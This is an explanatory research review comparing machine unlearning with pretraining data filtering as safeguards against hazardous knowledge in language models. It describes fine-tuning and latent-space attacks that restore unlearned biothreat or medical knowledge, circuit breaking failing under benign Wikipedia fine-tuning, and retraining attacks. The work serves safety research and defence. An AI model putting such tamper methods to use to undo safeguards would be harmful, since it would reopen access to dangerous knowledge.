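# Why fine-tuning restores suppressed knowledge faster than it teaches knowledge a language model never learned

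## Filtering, unlearning and the explanations for the gap between them

Machine unlearning modifies a trained model so that it stops showing some part of what it learned. Researchers study it in large language models mostly as a safeguard against misuse. For example, a developer may want a model that helps with ordinary biology but not with planning a biological attack. Data filtering pursues the same aim earlier, by removing the unwanted subject from the training text so that the model never learns it. Both kinds of model can appear not to know the subject when questioned, but in most published comparisons the unlearned model regains it after much less additional training than the filtered model needs to acquire it. This is a practical worry for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for download, because anyone can train a downloaded copy and nobody can withdraw it.

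Several explanations of the gap are in circulation, and they differ on whether better unlearning could close it.

### Weights, activations and training

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. Most of the weights are in matrices, arranged in layers that process the input one after another. The vectors that each layer computes are called activations, and they change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same. So a fact may be present in the weights without showing in the activations for a particular question, or may show in the activations of a middle layer and never reach the output.

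The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. For documents $x$ of $T$ tokens from a dataset $D$, the usual next-token loss is

$$L_D(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token after the tokens before it. Pretraining starts from random weights and lowers this loss over a very large corpus in many small steps, each of which moves the weights a little way against the gradient of the loss. Fine-tuning continues the process from the pretrained weights on a smaller, more specific dataset.

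Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper kind, low-rank adaptation, that leaves each original matrix $W_0$ frozen and trains only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad h = W_0x + BAx$$

Here $x$ is the input to the layer and $h$ is its output. $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, whereas $B$ and $A$ with $r = 8$ have 65,536 in total. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins at the original model. The rank limits the number of independent directions in which the correction can change the layer's output, but not the size of the change.

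Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough to adapt GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank as high as 12,288. Because ordinary fine-tuning often needs very little rank, restoring an unlearned subject with a low-rank adapter is informative mainly when a filtered model fails to learn the subject from the same data with an adapter of the same rank.

### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

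In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered whole documents in two stages. They first searched the training corpus for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. They kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was 91.58% of the pretraining documents. They then scored the rest with a classifier they had trained to tell threat-related text from general biology, and removed documents that scored above a threshold. In a stricter variant, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms. The filtered models trained on 550 billion tokens, as many as the unfiltered baseline, so a shorter training run cannot explain their missing knowledge.

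Filtering by document means that a harmless article containing two sentences of medicine is either kept with those sentences or removed entirely. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, trained on English documents, picked up basic French from short French phrases scattered through them. They therefore label individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the text but contribute nothing to the loss, so the model processes them as context but is never trained to predict them. The removal variant also replaces them with a placeholder token. Loss masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but Rathi and Radford point out that the model may still form representations of the masked words. Such a model could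 have some of the internal representations needed for medicine without having been trained to produce medical text.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, use the term "oracle model" for the ideal case, a model trained on data that contains nothing directly related to the unwanted capability. A real filtered model approximates the oracle only as well as the classifier used to filter its data allows. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, warn that even with sophisticated data selection, a model can still learn the subject from the remaining data.

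### Four ways of unlearning

$\theta_0$ denotes the weights of the reference model, which is trained on all the data. $\theta_u$ denotes those of the unlearned model, which a developer makes from the reference model, and $\theta_f$ those of the filtered model, whose training starts from random weights and never passes through $\theta_0$. Some experiments don't fit these definitions. Glarou and Jaggi, for example, apply an unlearning method to a model they have already filtered, so the result is not a $\theta_u$, and its relearning speed bears on a different question.

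Every method below needs a forget set $D_F$ of text from the unwanted subject and a retain set $D_R$ of text that the model should handle as it did before. $L_F$ and $L_R$ are the next-token losses on these sets. In privacy research, the two sets divide up the training data, but in capabilities research, as Lee and colleagues explain, they are curated samples, and the model may have learned the subject from documents in neither set.

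Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set. In its plain form the objective is just $-L_F(\theta)$. Lee and colleagues use a version named GradDiff, short for gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}(\theta) = -L_F(\theta) + L_R(\theta)$$

Minimising this lowers the probability the model assigns to the correct continuations of forget-set text. The forget term has no lower bound, because $-\log p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so training can keep lowering the objective by making the model's predictions ever more wrong. The method is known to damage general ability when developers apply it after pretraining.

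Entropy maximisation aims at uninformative outputs instead. With $U$ for the uniform distribution over the vocabulary $V$, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,U\big)\right] + L_R(\theta)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In this direction it equals $\log |V|$ minus the entropy of the model's prediction, so lowering it raises the entropy. The term cannot fall below zero, which it reaches when the model gives every token the same probability.

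RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, works on activations and ignores the output. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, draw a random unit vector $u$ once, keep it fixed, and train the activations on forget-set tokens toward a scaled-up copy of it. With $M_\theta(t)$ for the activations at a chosen layer on token $t$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\,\| M_\theta(t) - c\,u \|_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\,\| M_\theta(t) - M_{\theta_0}(t) \|_2^2$$

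where both averages run over the tokens of each text. The constant $c$ sets how large the misdirected activations become, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term, which holds the activations on retain-set text where they were in the reference model. The idea is that later layers can't process an oversized vector pointing in an arbitrary direction. Li and colleagues compute this loss at one layer and update only that layer and the two before it. They concede that, with so few layers changed, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

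Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, replaced the random target. Circuit breaking, in the version they call representation rerouting, makes the activations on forget-set text orthogonal to what they were in the reference model, so that they have no component left along the original direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}}(\theta) = c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(M_{\theta_0}(x_s), M_\theta(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\| M_{\theta_0}(x_r) - M_\theta(x_r) \|_2$$

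with $x_s$ from the forget set and $x_r$ from the retain set. The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, which stops the training once the two vectors are at right angles. Over $T$ steps the coefficients follow $c_s = \alpha(1 - t/2T)$ and $c_r = \alpha t/2T$: at the start all the weight lies on rerouting, and by the end the two terms count equally. Zou and colleagues designed the method to interrupt harmful answers in general, and O'Brien and colleagues apply it to knowledge of biological threats. In both cases the developers train LoRA adapters and leave the original matrices alone.

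None of the four objectives includes a term for what the weights still store. Gradient ascent and entropy maximisation are computed from the outputs, while RMU and circuit breaking are computed from the activations on forget-set text. Weights that still hold every fact could satisfy any of these objectives, provided that something keeps the facts from affecting the measured outputs or activations.

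### How evaluators measure recovery

Much of this research uses test questions from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues published together with RMU. Specialists wrote its 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and random guessing scores 25%. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and the developers screened out sensitive material, so a high score is a proxy for danger and doesn't establish that a model could help build a weapon. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, matters most for the comparison with filtering.

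To measure tamper resistance, evaluators fine-tune a model and track how fast its forget-domain performance rises. The fine-tuning is adversarial if the data come from the forget domain and benign if they are unrelated to it. For benign fine-tuning, O'Brien and colleagues use WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Glarou and Jaggi count the forget-domain tokens a model needs before its loss on unseen text from that domain falls to the unfiltered model's level. If $N(\theta)$ is that count, the observed gap is that $N(\theta_f)$ exceeds $N(\theta_u)$.

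Part of the gap may come from how knowledge is measured. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so fine-tuning can raise a score by teaching shortcuts rather than biology. They built two stricter versions. One keeps the 868 questions left after discarding those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other is a cloze test of 1,076 questions that scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options. The two formats can give different results for the same model. A model can also lower its loss on medical abstracts by learning their vocabulary and phrasing, so matching the reference model's loss doesn't guarantee that it has learned the same facts.

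The attack's settings also matter, because a learning rate that works well for one model may work poorly for another. Glarou and Jaggi therefore use, for each model, the learning rate and schedule that reach the threshold with the fewest tokens, and Lee and colleagues try several learning rates and report the most successful. Using one fixed setting for every model could widen or narrow the measured gap for reasons unrelated to what the models contain.

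### The four explanations

The masking explanation is that $N(\theta_u)$ is small because unlearning leaves the knowledge in the weights and blocks only its use in the output. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) describes a similar thin "wrapper" around capabilities that fine-tuning seems to have changed. To restore the knowledge, fine-tuning would only have to remove the block. If one block covers many facts, a few examples could restore access to all of them, including facts that the examples never mention.

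The missing-information explanation is about why $N(\theta_f)$ is large. A model can't infer the standard dose of a drug, for example, from the rest of its training, so a model that never saw the dose can only guess. The fine-tuning data have to supply every such fact, which sets a minimum number of tokens. That minimum depends on how many facts the test requires and how densely the data state them.

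The missing-machinery explanation is that the filtered model learns slowly because it lacks the features (directions in activation space that correspond to a concept) and circuits (groups of weights that compute one feature from others) that the reference model uses to handle the subject. It has to build them before it can absorb the facts efficiently. Invented facts can distinguish this explanation from missing information. If a researcher makes up a set of drugs and teaches them to both $\theta_u$ and $\theta_f$, neither model starts with any information about them. The two should therefore learn equally fast if $\theta_f$ was slow only because it lacked information, but $\theta_u$ should still be faster if $\theta_f$ lacks machinery.

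According to the distance explanation, an unlearned model lies close in weight space to $\theta_0$, which has the knowledge, so a small change in weights restores it. But what matters is the distance to the nearest weights that perform well on the forget domain, which may not be $\theta_0$. $\|\theta_u - \theta_0\|$ and $\|\theta_f - \theta_0\|$ are therefore only upper bounds on how far the unlearned and filtered models have to move. The bound for the filtered model may be very loose, since that model can become competent in the domain without getting near $\theta_0$.

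Lee and colleagues provide a way to vary the distance on purpose. They shrink an unlearned model's weights and mix in random noise $N_{\text{rand}}$:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N_{\text{rand}}$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the model's weights move from their old values to pure noise of scale $\beta$. The noise also damages whatever the weights store, so slower relearning after this treatment would fit the distance explanation and the masking explanation equally well.

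Most of these explanations can be true together. Masking describes $\theta_u$, which may recover quickly because it lost little. Missing information and missing machinery describe $\theta_f$, which may learn slowly because it has facts and features to gain. Measurement distortion is compatible with any mixture of these, since it affects the size of the gap. Distance and masking overlap, but neither implies the other. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer, and the next layer's weights to match, gives a model far from $\theta_0$ that computes the same function, while a small change in the right few weights might destroy a fact for good.

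Masking conflicts mainly with the explanation that unlearning erases the facts but leaves the machinery intact. A model unlearned in this way would still relearn faster than a filtered one because it would already have the features, but it would not regain a fact that the fine-tuning data omit. Which explanation is right affects whether the gap can close. If masking is right, a method that erased the facts should raise $N(\theta_u)$. If the facts are already erased and the machinery speeds relearning, a developer would have to remove the machinery too, and the model probably uses much of it for the subjects it retains.

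### What each explanation predicts

One of the tests uses a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read an answer from a model's activations, whatever the model outputs. In the matched-outputs test, researchers train two models to give the same outputs as an oracle, one starting from $\theta_0$ and the other from random weights. They then compare how fast each model relearns the subject.

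| Test | Masking | Missing information | Missing machinery | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts absent from the fine-tuning data | $\theta_u$ regains them | $\theta_f$ stays at guessing level on them | $\theta_f$ is slow even on facts that the data contain | $\theta_u$ regains them if training moves it back toward $\theta_0$ |
| Benign fine-tuning | Can restore the subject in $\theta_u$ | Teaches $\theta_f$ nothing about the subject | Builds little of what $\theta_f$ lacks | Restores $\theta_u$ only if unrelated data happen to move it the right way |
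| Probes | Can find answers in $\theta_u$ that its outputs don't show | Find no answers in $\theta_f$ | Find few features for the subject in $\theta_f$ | No direct prediction |
| Matched outputs | The model started from $\theta_0$ relearns faster | The model started from random weights must get the facts from the data | The model started from random weights must build the features | The model started from $\theta_0$ relearns faster |
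| Weight distance | Often small for $\theta_u$, but need not be | No direct prediction | $\theta_f$ has to change substantially to learn the subject | Relearning takes longer the farther a model is from competent weights |
| Low-rank updates | A small rank is enough for $\theta_u$ | The rank that $\theta_f$ needs may grow with the number of facts | $\theta_f$ needs more rank than $\theta_u$ on the same data | A short update is enough for $\theta_u$, whatever its rank |

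Facts absent from the fine-tuning data give the cleanest separation, because the model can't learn them directly from that data. The evaluator still needs $\theta_f$ as a control, in case the missing facts are easy to guess or follow from others. The matched-outputs test can't distinguish masking from distance, since a model that starts from $\theta_0$ may both keep the facts and stay close to $\theta_0$.

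Low-rank recovery needs careful interpretation when the developer used circuit breaking. If the unlearned model is the original plus a LoRA correction $BA$, subtracting $BA$ restores the original weights $\theta_0$ exactly, as Hu and colleagues note for LoRA in general. A low-rank update that reverses the unlearning therefore exists, and the open question is whether fine-tuning finds it or another equally small one.

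## Measuring how much longer filtered models hold out

Every test in that table is meant to explain why an unlearned model needs less fine-tuning than a filtered one. Two studies that pretrained filtered models from scratch and fine-tuned them alongside unlearned ones give different estimates of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtered models needed more than ten times as much fine-tuning, while Rathi and Radford report 1.5 to 13 times as much, depending on the kind of filtering.

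### Filtering biology out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained each model on 500 billion tokens of English web text, then on 50 billion tokens of "annealing" data. In annealing, developers restart the learning rate and raise the share of scientific and instructional text. The strong filter used only blocked terms in both stages and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter was the same in pretraining, but in annealing a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and removed 4.96% of the annealing documents.

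They made the unlearned models by applying circuit breaking to the unfiltered baseline. They chose circuit breaking because an earlier benchmark by Che and colleagues had found it the most tamper-resistant method available. A second version added latent adversarial training, in which an adversary perturbs the model's activations to bring out the unwanted answers while the model is trained to withhold them.

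The table below shows the models' scores before any fine-tuning. The robust column covers the stricter multiple-choice version of the test, and the shortcut column covers the 405 questions that version omits. MMLU is a general exam benchmark covering 57 subjects.

| Model | All WMDP-Bio | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
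| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% | 26.77% | 44.82% |

Both filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the cloze test, but nine or ten points above it on the robust multiple-choice questions. The paper's tables disagree by up to 0.7 points on the robust questions, so the small difference between the two filters on those questions means little. The circuit-broken models showed slightly less of the knowledge than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions and slightly more on the cloze test, so an evaluator who only asked questions would have had little reason to prefer either kind of model.

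Fine-tuning separated the filtered models from the circuit-broken one. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model for two passes over the WMDP-Bio forget set, the papers they had drawn the blocked terms from, for a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. They ran this attack four times per model, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA, and plotted the average. Accuracy rose in every model. They report that the circuit-broken model returned to the baseline's level after a little fine-tuning, while the filtered models were still noticeably below it at the end.

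The claimed advantage of more than tenfold is a lower bound, because the runs stopped before the filtered models caught up. But averaging over four runs makes every defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker would keep only the most successful run. O'Brien and colleagues warn that better attacks than theirs probably exist.

The forget set used for fine-tuning includes papers from which specialists wrote WMDP-Bio questions. The filtered models were therefore trained for two passes over a corpus that contained answers to at least some of the test, and they still didn't reach a baseline whose only exposure to the subject came from ordinary training. The absence of the facts can't fully explain this, because the attack supplied many of them. The missing-information explanation works only if a model must also see a fact several times, or in several wordings, before it can answer a question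 about it. The missing-machinery explanation is that the filtered models learn inefficiently from the papers, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two.

### Fine-tuning on Wikipedia

O'Brien and colleagues then repeated the procedure with WikiText instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on biothreat questions didn't change.

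The filtered models were fine-tuned on the same WikiText articles and gained nothing, so the circuit-broken model's gains can't be explained by biology in those articles. It must have kept most of what it needed to answer, as the masking explanation predicts. WikiText is also an extreme case of fine-tuning data that omit the tested facts, a design the next section discusses.

Circuit breaking plausibly depends on a precise correction, and nothing in its objective preserves that correction when someone later trains the model on other text. Ordinary drift in the weights could be enough to spoil it. The distance explanation could also explain the result, but only if training on unrelated articles happens to push the weights back toward competence. The experiment tested only circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial training, so it doesn't show whether RMU or gradient ascent would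 fail in the same way.

### How much fine-tuning 305 million tokens is

Set against pretraining, the attack is small:

$$\frac{305\ \text{million}}{550\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.00055 = 0.055\%$$

That is about one token for every 1,800 in the original training run, and half of the attack's tokens are repeats because it goes through the papers twice. If the documents that the strong filter removed were of average length, they contained roughly 47 billion tokens, and the attack put back less than 1% of that volume. Much of the removed text was harmless, though, so the attack restored a larger share of the relevant text.

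O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the harder constraint, and point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. This argument applies only to attackers with little data, and they say they don't expect a filtered model to hold out against someone with a large specialist corpus.

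### Filtering medicine by document and by token

Rathi and Radford give actual ratios because they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss matched the unfiltered model's. They had trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, with medicine as the forget domain. For the unlearned model, they ran RMU for 1,000 steps, well past the point where the model's loss on medical text began to level off.

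At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while loss masking took 3 times as many and token removal 13 times as many. Tamper resistance therefore depends on the filtering method. Token removal took almost nine times as many tokens to undo as document filtering, a much bigger difference than the one between document filtering and RMU.

Document filtering probably did poorly here because it left a lot of medical text in the training data. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of documents contain no medical tokens, but their document classifier flagged just 18% as medical. At least 59% of all documents must therefore have passed the filter with some medical tokens in them. O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more aggressively for a narrower subject. Their list of blocked terms caught 98% of the threat-related documents in a labelled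 test set, but also produced many false alarms. This difference may be a large part of why Rathi and Radford found a gap of 1.5 times for document filtering and O'Brien and colleagues found one of more than ten times, although the two studies also differ in model size and unlearning method.

Rathi and Radford measured how much pretraining compute an unfiltered model needs to match a filtered model's loss on medical text. For their largest models, it needed about a thirtieth of the filtered model's compute when the filter removed documents, and less than a seven-thousandth when it removed tokens. These ratios measure how ignorant the filtered model is before an attack, not how much fine-tuning an attack needs. Attacking the token-removal model took only 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as attacking a model treated with RMU.

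The difference between loss masking and token removal is more direct evidence about the explanations. The loss-masked model, which had seen the medical tokens as context, relearned medicine with less than a quarter of the data that the token-removal model needed. It may have already built representations of medical words, which would fit the missing-machinery explanation. In the token-removal model, which had seen only placeholders, even the input vectors for rare medical terms would be close to untrained. But the loss-masked model may also have learned some medical facts, because predicting the ordinary words around a drug's name can teach a model something about the drug. The result therefore supports the missing-machinery explanation but doesn't separate its effect from that of retained facts.

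The gap also grew with scale. Rathi and Radford measure the compute needed for recovery as a share of pretraining compute. That share was smaller for larger models of every kind, but it fell faster for RMU than for the filtered models. Because larger models also use far more pretraining compute, the absolute number of tokens needed for recovery may not have fallen. Rathi and Radford's largest model has 1.8 billion parameters, and they note that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses, which would reverse the trend.

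### The shapes of the loss curves

The model unlearned with RMU began fine-tuning with a loss of 10.73 on medical text, about three times the token-removal model's loss of about 3.6. In the usual natural-log units, these losses correspond to choosing evenly among some 46,000 tokens and 36 tokens, respectively. The RMU model's loss dropped steeply within a couple of steps, whereas the filtered models improved gradually throughout.

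A couple of fine-tuning steps can't teach a model medicine, so a steep drop in loss is good evidence that RMU blocked most of the model's predictive ability without removing it. But much of that ability has nothing to do with medicine. RMU scrambles the activations on medical papers, which also disrupts the model's grasp of grammar and common words in those papers. Recovering those would greatly lower the loss without restoring any medical knowledge. The recovery of medical knowledge shows up in the last part of the curve, from roughly the loss at which a filtered model starts down to the unfiltered model's loss. The unlearned model's advantage there is much smaller than the first few steps suggest, and its overall advantage over document filtering is 1.5 times.

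### Choices that change the measured gap

These curves also show how much depends on the recovery threshold. Write $\theta^{(n)}$ for a model's weights after $n$ tokens of fine-tuning, and let $\tau$ be the loss that counts as recovery. Then

$$N_\tau(\theta) = \min\{\,n : L_F(\theta^{(n)}) \le \tau\,\}, \qquad R_\tau = \frac{N_\tau(\theta_f)}{N_\tau(\theta_u)}$$

where $L_F$ is the loss on unseen text from the forget domain. With $\tau$ at the unfiltered model's loss, $R_\tau$ is 13 for token removal against RMU. With $\tau = 4$, the token-removal model passes before fine-tuning begins, so $R_\tau$ is zero and the unlearned model looks more resistant. A threshold is only informative if both models start on the wrong side of it.

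If the filtered model hasn't crossed the threshold when the budget $B$ runs out, the experiment gives only the lower bound $R_\tau \ge B/N_\tau(\theta_u)$. The reported gap then depends on how long the evaluators trained. It also depends on whether the target is the unfiltered model before or after the same fine-tuning. The second target is harder to reach because fine-tuning improves the unfiltered model too.

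Comparing step counts can be misleading when batch sizes differ. Each step in the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues covers 16 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, or at most about 33,000 in total. Their survey of earlier attacks lists one study with 3,000 steps, about a third as many as their own, but each of its batches held a single example, so it processed only as many examples as 188 of their steps would. Another study in the survey ran at most 500 steps with batches of up to 128, so it may have processed over twenty times as many examples as the first in a sixth of the steps. Counting tokens is fairer, though it still treats a second pass over the same paper as equal to a first pass over a new one.

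Choosing between corpus loss and benchmark accuracy is harder. Loss changes smoothly and uses every token, which makes it good for locating a threshold. Rathi and Radford point out that it also favours loss masking, a method that acts directly on the loss for medical tokens, so they also tested their largest models on medical exam questions and free-form answers. The filtered models scored around chance on two of the exams. But the relearning ratios were calculated from loss alone, so someone who wants to know how soon a model can answer medical questions again would have to repeat the measurement with questions.

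O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate for all their fine-tuning attacks, which may have widened the gap they found. Rathi and Radford searched for the rate that trained their models fastest, and selected rates 15 to 50 times higher. Larger models often need lower rates, so this doesn't show that the single rate was a poor choice. But a low rate could hold back a filtered model, which has a whole subject to learn, while an unlearned model that only has to lose a block on what it already knows may recover at almost any rate. Searching for the fastest rate for each model would show whether the single rate affected the gap.

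### Multiple-choice shortcuts

The longest-answer rule scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, between the strongly filtered model's score and the unfiltered model's. If fine-tuning taught the filtered model that rule but no biology, its score would rise by six points and close almost half the gap to the unfiltered model. An evaluator would probably report this as partial recovery of hazardous knowledge.

The answer options also contain cues. The three models that O'Brien and colleagues used to find the shortcut questions scored between 50% and 55% from those options alone. On the questions all three got right, the strongly filtered model scores 49%, although it does no better than guessing on the cloze test.

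Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format could cause the opposite error, making a filtered model appear to have less knowledge than it does. To check for this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained blocked terms. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, so the difference between them did not change.

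Latent-space attacks also suggest that scores can rise without knowledge. In these attacks, the evaluator searches for a perturbation of the activations that makes the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applies it to the rest of the test. The attacks were surprisingly effective on the filtered models when the test was multiple-choice, but failed when it was in cloze form. Thirty-two questions can't supply the facts for hundreds of others, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbation brings out general heuristics for picking an option.

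O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen filtering with misinformation. They had a language model rewrite the forget-set papers with false biology, then mixed the rewritten versions into the annealing data. They expected this to lower scores, but it more often raised them. They guess that even false text about biology helped the model exploit the tests. It may also have taught the model some of the subject's vocabulary and features, in which case test shortcuts explain only part of the rise. Either way, a higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model has learned or recovered true facts.

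### Filtering toxic text gives less protection

Filtering doesn't always make a model harder to tamper with. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 papers on filtering out toxic and other harmful text, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues (not the team that made WMDP). Both found that after safety training, filtered models were sometimes less robust to certain adversarial prompts than unfiltered ones. Both teams proposed that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

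O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on two of Maini's models, a baseline and a filtered one, each with 1.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned both models for about 1,200 steps on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests, then had GPT-4o grade the answers to 250 new requests. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the baseline, and it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. Circuit breaking, which had failed quickly on biology, was effective here.

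To reconcile this with their main result, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities. Knowledge is precise information, such as a scientific fact, that comes from a small subset of the training documents. A propensity is a tendency, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, that a model can show without any specific knowledge. They suggest that filtering protects against knowledge but not propensities.

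The missing-information explanation predicts this. If filtering works by withholding information, it should achieve little where there is little information to withhold. Fine-tuning has to supply thousands of separate facts to restore knowledge of a science, but a tendency to comply is closer to a single setting, which a few thousand examples are more than enough to change.

Rathi and Radford offer a related account that doesn't depend on the same division. Training data filtered for toxicity still contains the words that make up toxic text, in other contexts, whereas data filtered for medicine contains hardly any medical terms. On this view, resistance depends on how much of the behaviour a model can assemble from the remaining text. Resistance would then be a matter of degree, and some knowledge would be easy to restore. For instance, a model might still be able to assemble a dangerous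 procedure from well-known steps after every document describing it had been removed.

Rathi and Radford's experiments on refusals also complicate the idea that a model has to understand a subject to handle it safely. They trained chat models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The token-removal model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Both filtered models had lost medical knowledge, so the difference must come from how their data was filtered. This is evidence about safety training, however, and they didn't test whether fine-tuning could undo the refusals.

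The comparison between biology and toxicity is a weak test of the distinction between knowledge and propensities. The toxicity models were about a quarter the size of the biology models and had been through instruction training. The attack and the measure of success also differed, and the toxicity filter may have let more through. A better test would filter one corpus twice, once to remove a body of facts and once to remove a behaviour, with equally accurate classifiers. It would then train a model on each version and attack both in the same way. Until someone does that, the distinction is a reasonable hypothesis that fits the published results.

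### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can also use facts it never learned if the prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of forget-set papers, then tested filtered models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The models scored close to chance without the abstract and near the unfiltered baseline with it. Circuit-broken versions of the filtered models resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

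This limits how far the missing-machinery explanation can go, since a model with no usable representation of biology shouldn't be able to read an abstract and pick the right answer. The test is easy, though, because O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial, and matching words between the abstract and the options may often be enough. The filtered models score slightly below the baseline, which could mean that background knowledge still helps. They evidently read well enough to use a biological fact, but they may still lack the more specialised features that would let them store thousands of them quickly.

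## Testing whether unlearned facts are still in the weights

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on papers that contained some of the answers they later tested. An unlearned model that improves after such training may have learned those answers again, or it may never have lost them. An evaluator can tell which happened by fine-tuning the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that nobody could work out from the first set. If the model then does much better than guessing, the tested facts must already have been in its weights.

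### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test on this idea. After the developer unlearns a set of facts, the evaluator randomly splits the set into two groups, $T$ and $V$, fine-tunes the unlearned model on $T$, and measures its accuracy on $V$. Deeb and Roger call this attack retraining on T, or RTT. The developer unlearned both groups together, so if a block covers the whole subject, training on $T$ should also weaken it for $V$.

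They also define what it means to remove a fact. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Suppose the true answer had been 1949, and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. With $Y$ for the answer and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

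$$I(U(\theta_0);\,Y) = 0$$

where the mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for billions of weights, so accuracy on $V$ stands in for it. High accuracy shows that the weights still carry the information. Low accuracy shows only that RTT didn't get it out, and a better attack might.

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and four sets of facts:

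- Years contains major events of the 20th century and their dates.
- MMLU is the exam benchmark, which they regrouped into ten broad categories with little in common. Four made up $T$, one was $V$, and the other five were the retain set.
- WMDP-Deduped is what remained of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP after they removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. Only 785 survived.
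- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth. Its facts are independent by construction, but no model knows them from pretraining, so Deeb and Roger first had to teach them by fine-tuning.

Each group had 157 questions, so $T$ had 628 and $V$ had 157. They tested GradDiff, RMU and a method that trains the model on sentences stating wrong answers. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and scoring, because unlearning should remove a fact in every format. For RTT, they tried six learning rates with six passes over the data and reported results for the most successful setting, averaged over two choices of $V$.

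### Recovery in pretrained and fine-tuned facts

For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, RTT restored accuracy on $V$ to near its original level. When unlearning had lowered accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%, RTT recovered at least 88% of the reference model's accuracy for every unlearning method.

To test whether this 5% limit had made the unlearning too gentle, Deeb and Roger raised the strength of RMU on Years until accuracy on retained questions dropped to 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after RTT. RTT often worked even when they left out the retain term. These methods could wreck a model's other abilities and still leave the forgotten facts recoverable, so the need to protect retained skills can't be the main reason the facts survived.

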